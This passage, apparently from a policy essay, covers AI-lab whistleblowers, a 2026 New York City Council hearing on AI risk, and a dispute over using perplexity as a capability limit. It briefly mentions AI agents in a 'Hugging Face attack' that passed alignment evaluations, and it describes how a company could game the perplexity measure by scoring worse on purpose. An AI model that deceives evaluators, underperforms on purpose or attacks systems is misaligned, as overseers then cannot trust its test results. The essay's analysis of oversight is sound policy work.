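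The researchers' warning about fear is hard to test, because there is no record of people who stay silent. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That did not happen, at least at first, and METR was one of the assessors in the company's November pilot. The researchers had also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would protect the company as much as its staff.

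### Testimony in New York

On 5 October, the New York City Council held a hearing on AI, its first hearing of all 51 members since 2022. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, testified at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Menin had proposed a package of AI bills.

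Coxon had announced his resignation on X on 8 September, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed and that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. The posts drew more than 100 million views within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that three senators who had disagreed about AI then backed the same legislation. "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency," one House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

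Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had spent three years collecting evidence for officials, and probably few of its reports moved Congress as quickly. But Coxon had not worked on safety. He spent three years at the two companies on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He knew how fast the models were improving, but other people measured their dangers.

At the hearing he said it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). Nobody can check this forecast against a measurement. He gave something closer to first-hand evidence when he told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". His claim about how much code AI writes is consistent with Anthropic's own figures,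 and a council member, an auditor or a reporter could investigate how carefully people check it.

Gioino reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk is. Their answers may have been honest, because nobody knows. But a council member who heard only Anthropic's answer would not have learned that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, had publicly given a number, or why he chose it.

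Two other witnesses testified under subpoena, which the council rarely uses. Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, said the companies are bad, and getting worse, at noticing when a model's aims have gone wrong. He gave the example of the Hugging Face attack, saying the agents involved had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations". If he is right about the scores, legislators should be wary of any company that offers good test results as proof of safety. But Kokotajlo left OpenAI two years before the attack, so he could not have seen the evidence as an employee.

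The other was Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June because Google had signed a contract with the Pentagon. He put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". He also gave the hearing's only detailed account of policy staff at work. Turner had written a 25-page document of contract language and oversight measures, because he thought the contract placed no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter. Turner said they "never finished evaluating it" and that Google signed "while they waited".

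This is only Turner's account. Dafoe and Larter were the obvious people to evaluate contract terms, and Turner's proposals were not a test result they were concealing. Turner did not say that they opposed him. If his account is accurate, sending the pages to the policy executives had the same effect as rejecting them, without Hassabis having to say no.

### A limit on capabilities

By the end of the year, technical leaders were proposing policy themselves. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

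A limit needs a measure, and theirs came from Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each word that might come next. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* words that actually came, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. If that probability rises to one in four, the perplexity falls to 4. The measure is attractive because it is a single number that any company can calculate on the same text.

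Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds, which can make it a better hacker or programmer without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its model this way. A company could also game the measure more simply, by slightly blurring the probabilities its model reports so that it scores worse on the agreed text than it could.

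Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed the July petition for "technical and governance tools", and the measure was an early attempt at one. Within four days, governments heard the case against it from Kaplan, who could explain it and attached data. If the two companies' policy departments had first worked out a joint position, the disagreement might have stayed private. Kaplan co-founded OpenAI's closest competitor, so officials should not treat him as neutral, but others can use his figures to test his argument without trusting him.

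### One authorised voice or direct speech

Companies have good reasons for choosing who may speak for them, most obviously confidentiality. Transcripts of agents breaking into a company's systems may help other attackers do the same, and unpublished training methods are valuable to competitors. Balesni removed sensitive details from what he shared, but an employee who decides alone what is sensitive may misjudge it and harm the company.

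Accuracy is another reason. A large company's safety work involves hundreds of people, each of whom sees only part of it. A researcher who reports a test result may not know that a colleague has since found a fault in the test, but a department that collects everyone's results should. The new state laws and the Federal Trade Commission's investigation have also increased the legal risk, so a company's lawyers will worry that a court might treat an employee's careless remark as the company's own.

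Each of these arguments is stronger for a company's positions than for its findings. OpenAI decides whether to support a bill, and it makes sense for one department to announce that decision. Even then, the company's authorised statements can be hard to believe, as OpenAI's were on the Illinois liability shield. Test results, however, are matters of fact, and an official who wants to know how sure the testers are needs to be able to ask one of them.

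Secrecy also makes those who speak out less useful. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories gave few details. Employees who may not disclose evidence can only say that they are alarmed, and the company can then dismiss their concerns as unsupported. Coxon's testimony had some of the same weakness, which may be partly why the council heard much more about probabilities than about tests.

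METR's six days at OpenAI suggest a workable compromise. The company set the terms in advance, its researchers talked directly to the investigators, and the public could read the terms. The arrangement lacked a written rule on what Korbak could say, or at least one that both sides recognise. Such a rule could name the people who may talk to an assessor, list the material that is off limits and protect anyone who follows it. OpenAI would lose some freedom to decide afterwards that a conversation had gone too far.

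Legislators can use subpoenas to get direct evidence without waiting for companies to write such rules. The New York council subpoenaed two people, both of whom had already left their jobs. A current tester would know this year's results, and an employer would find it much harder to punish them for answering a subpoena than for talking to METR.
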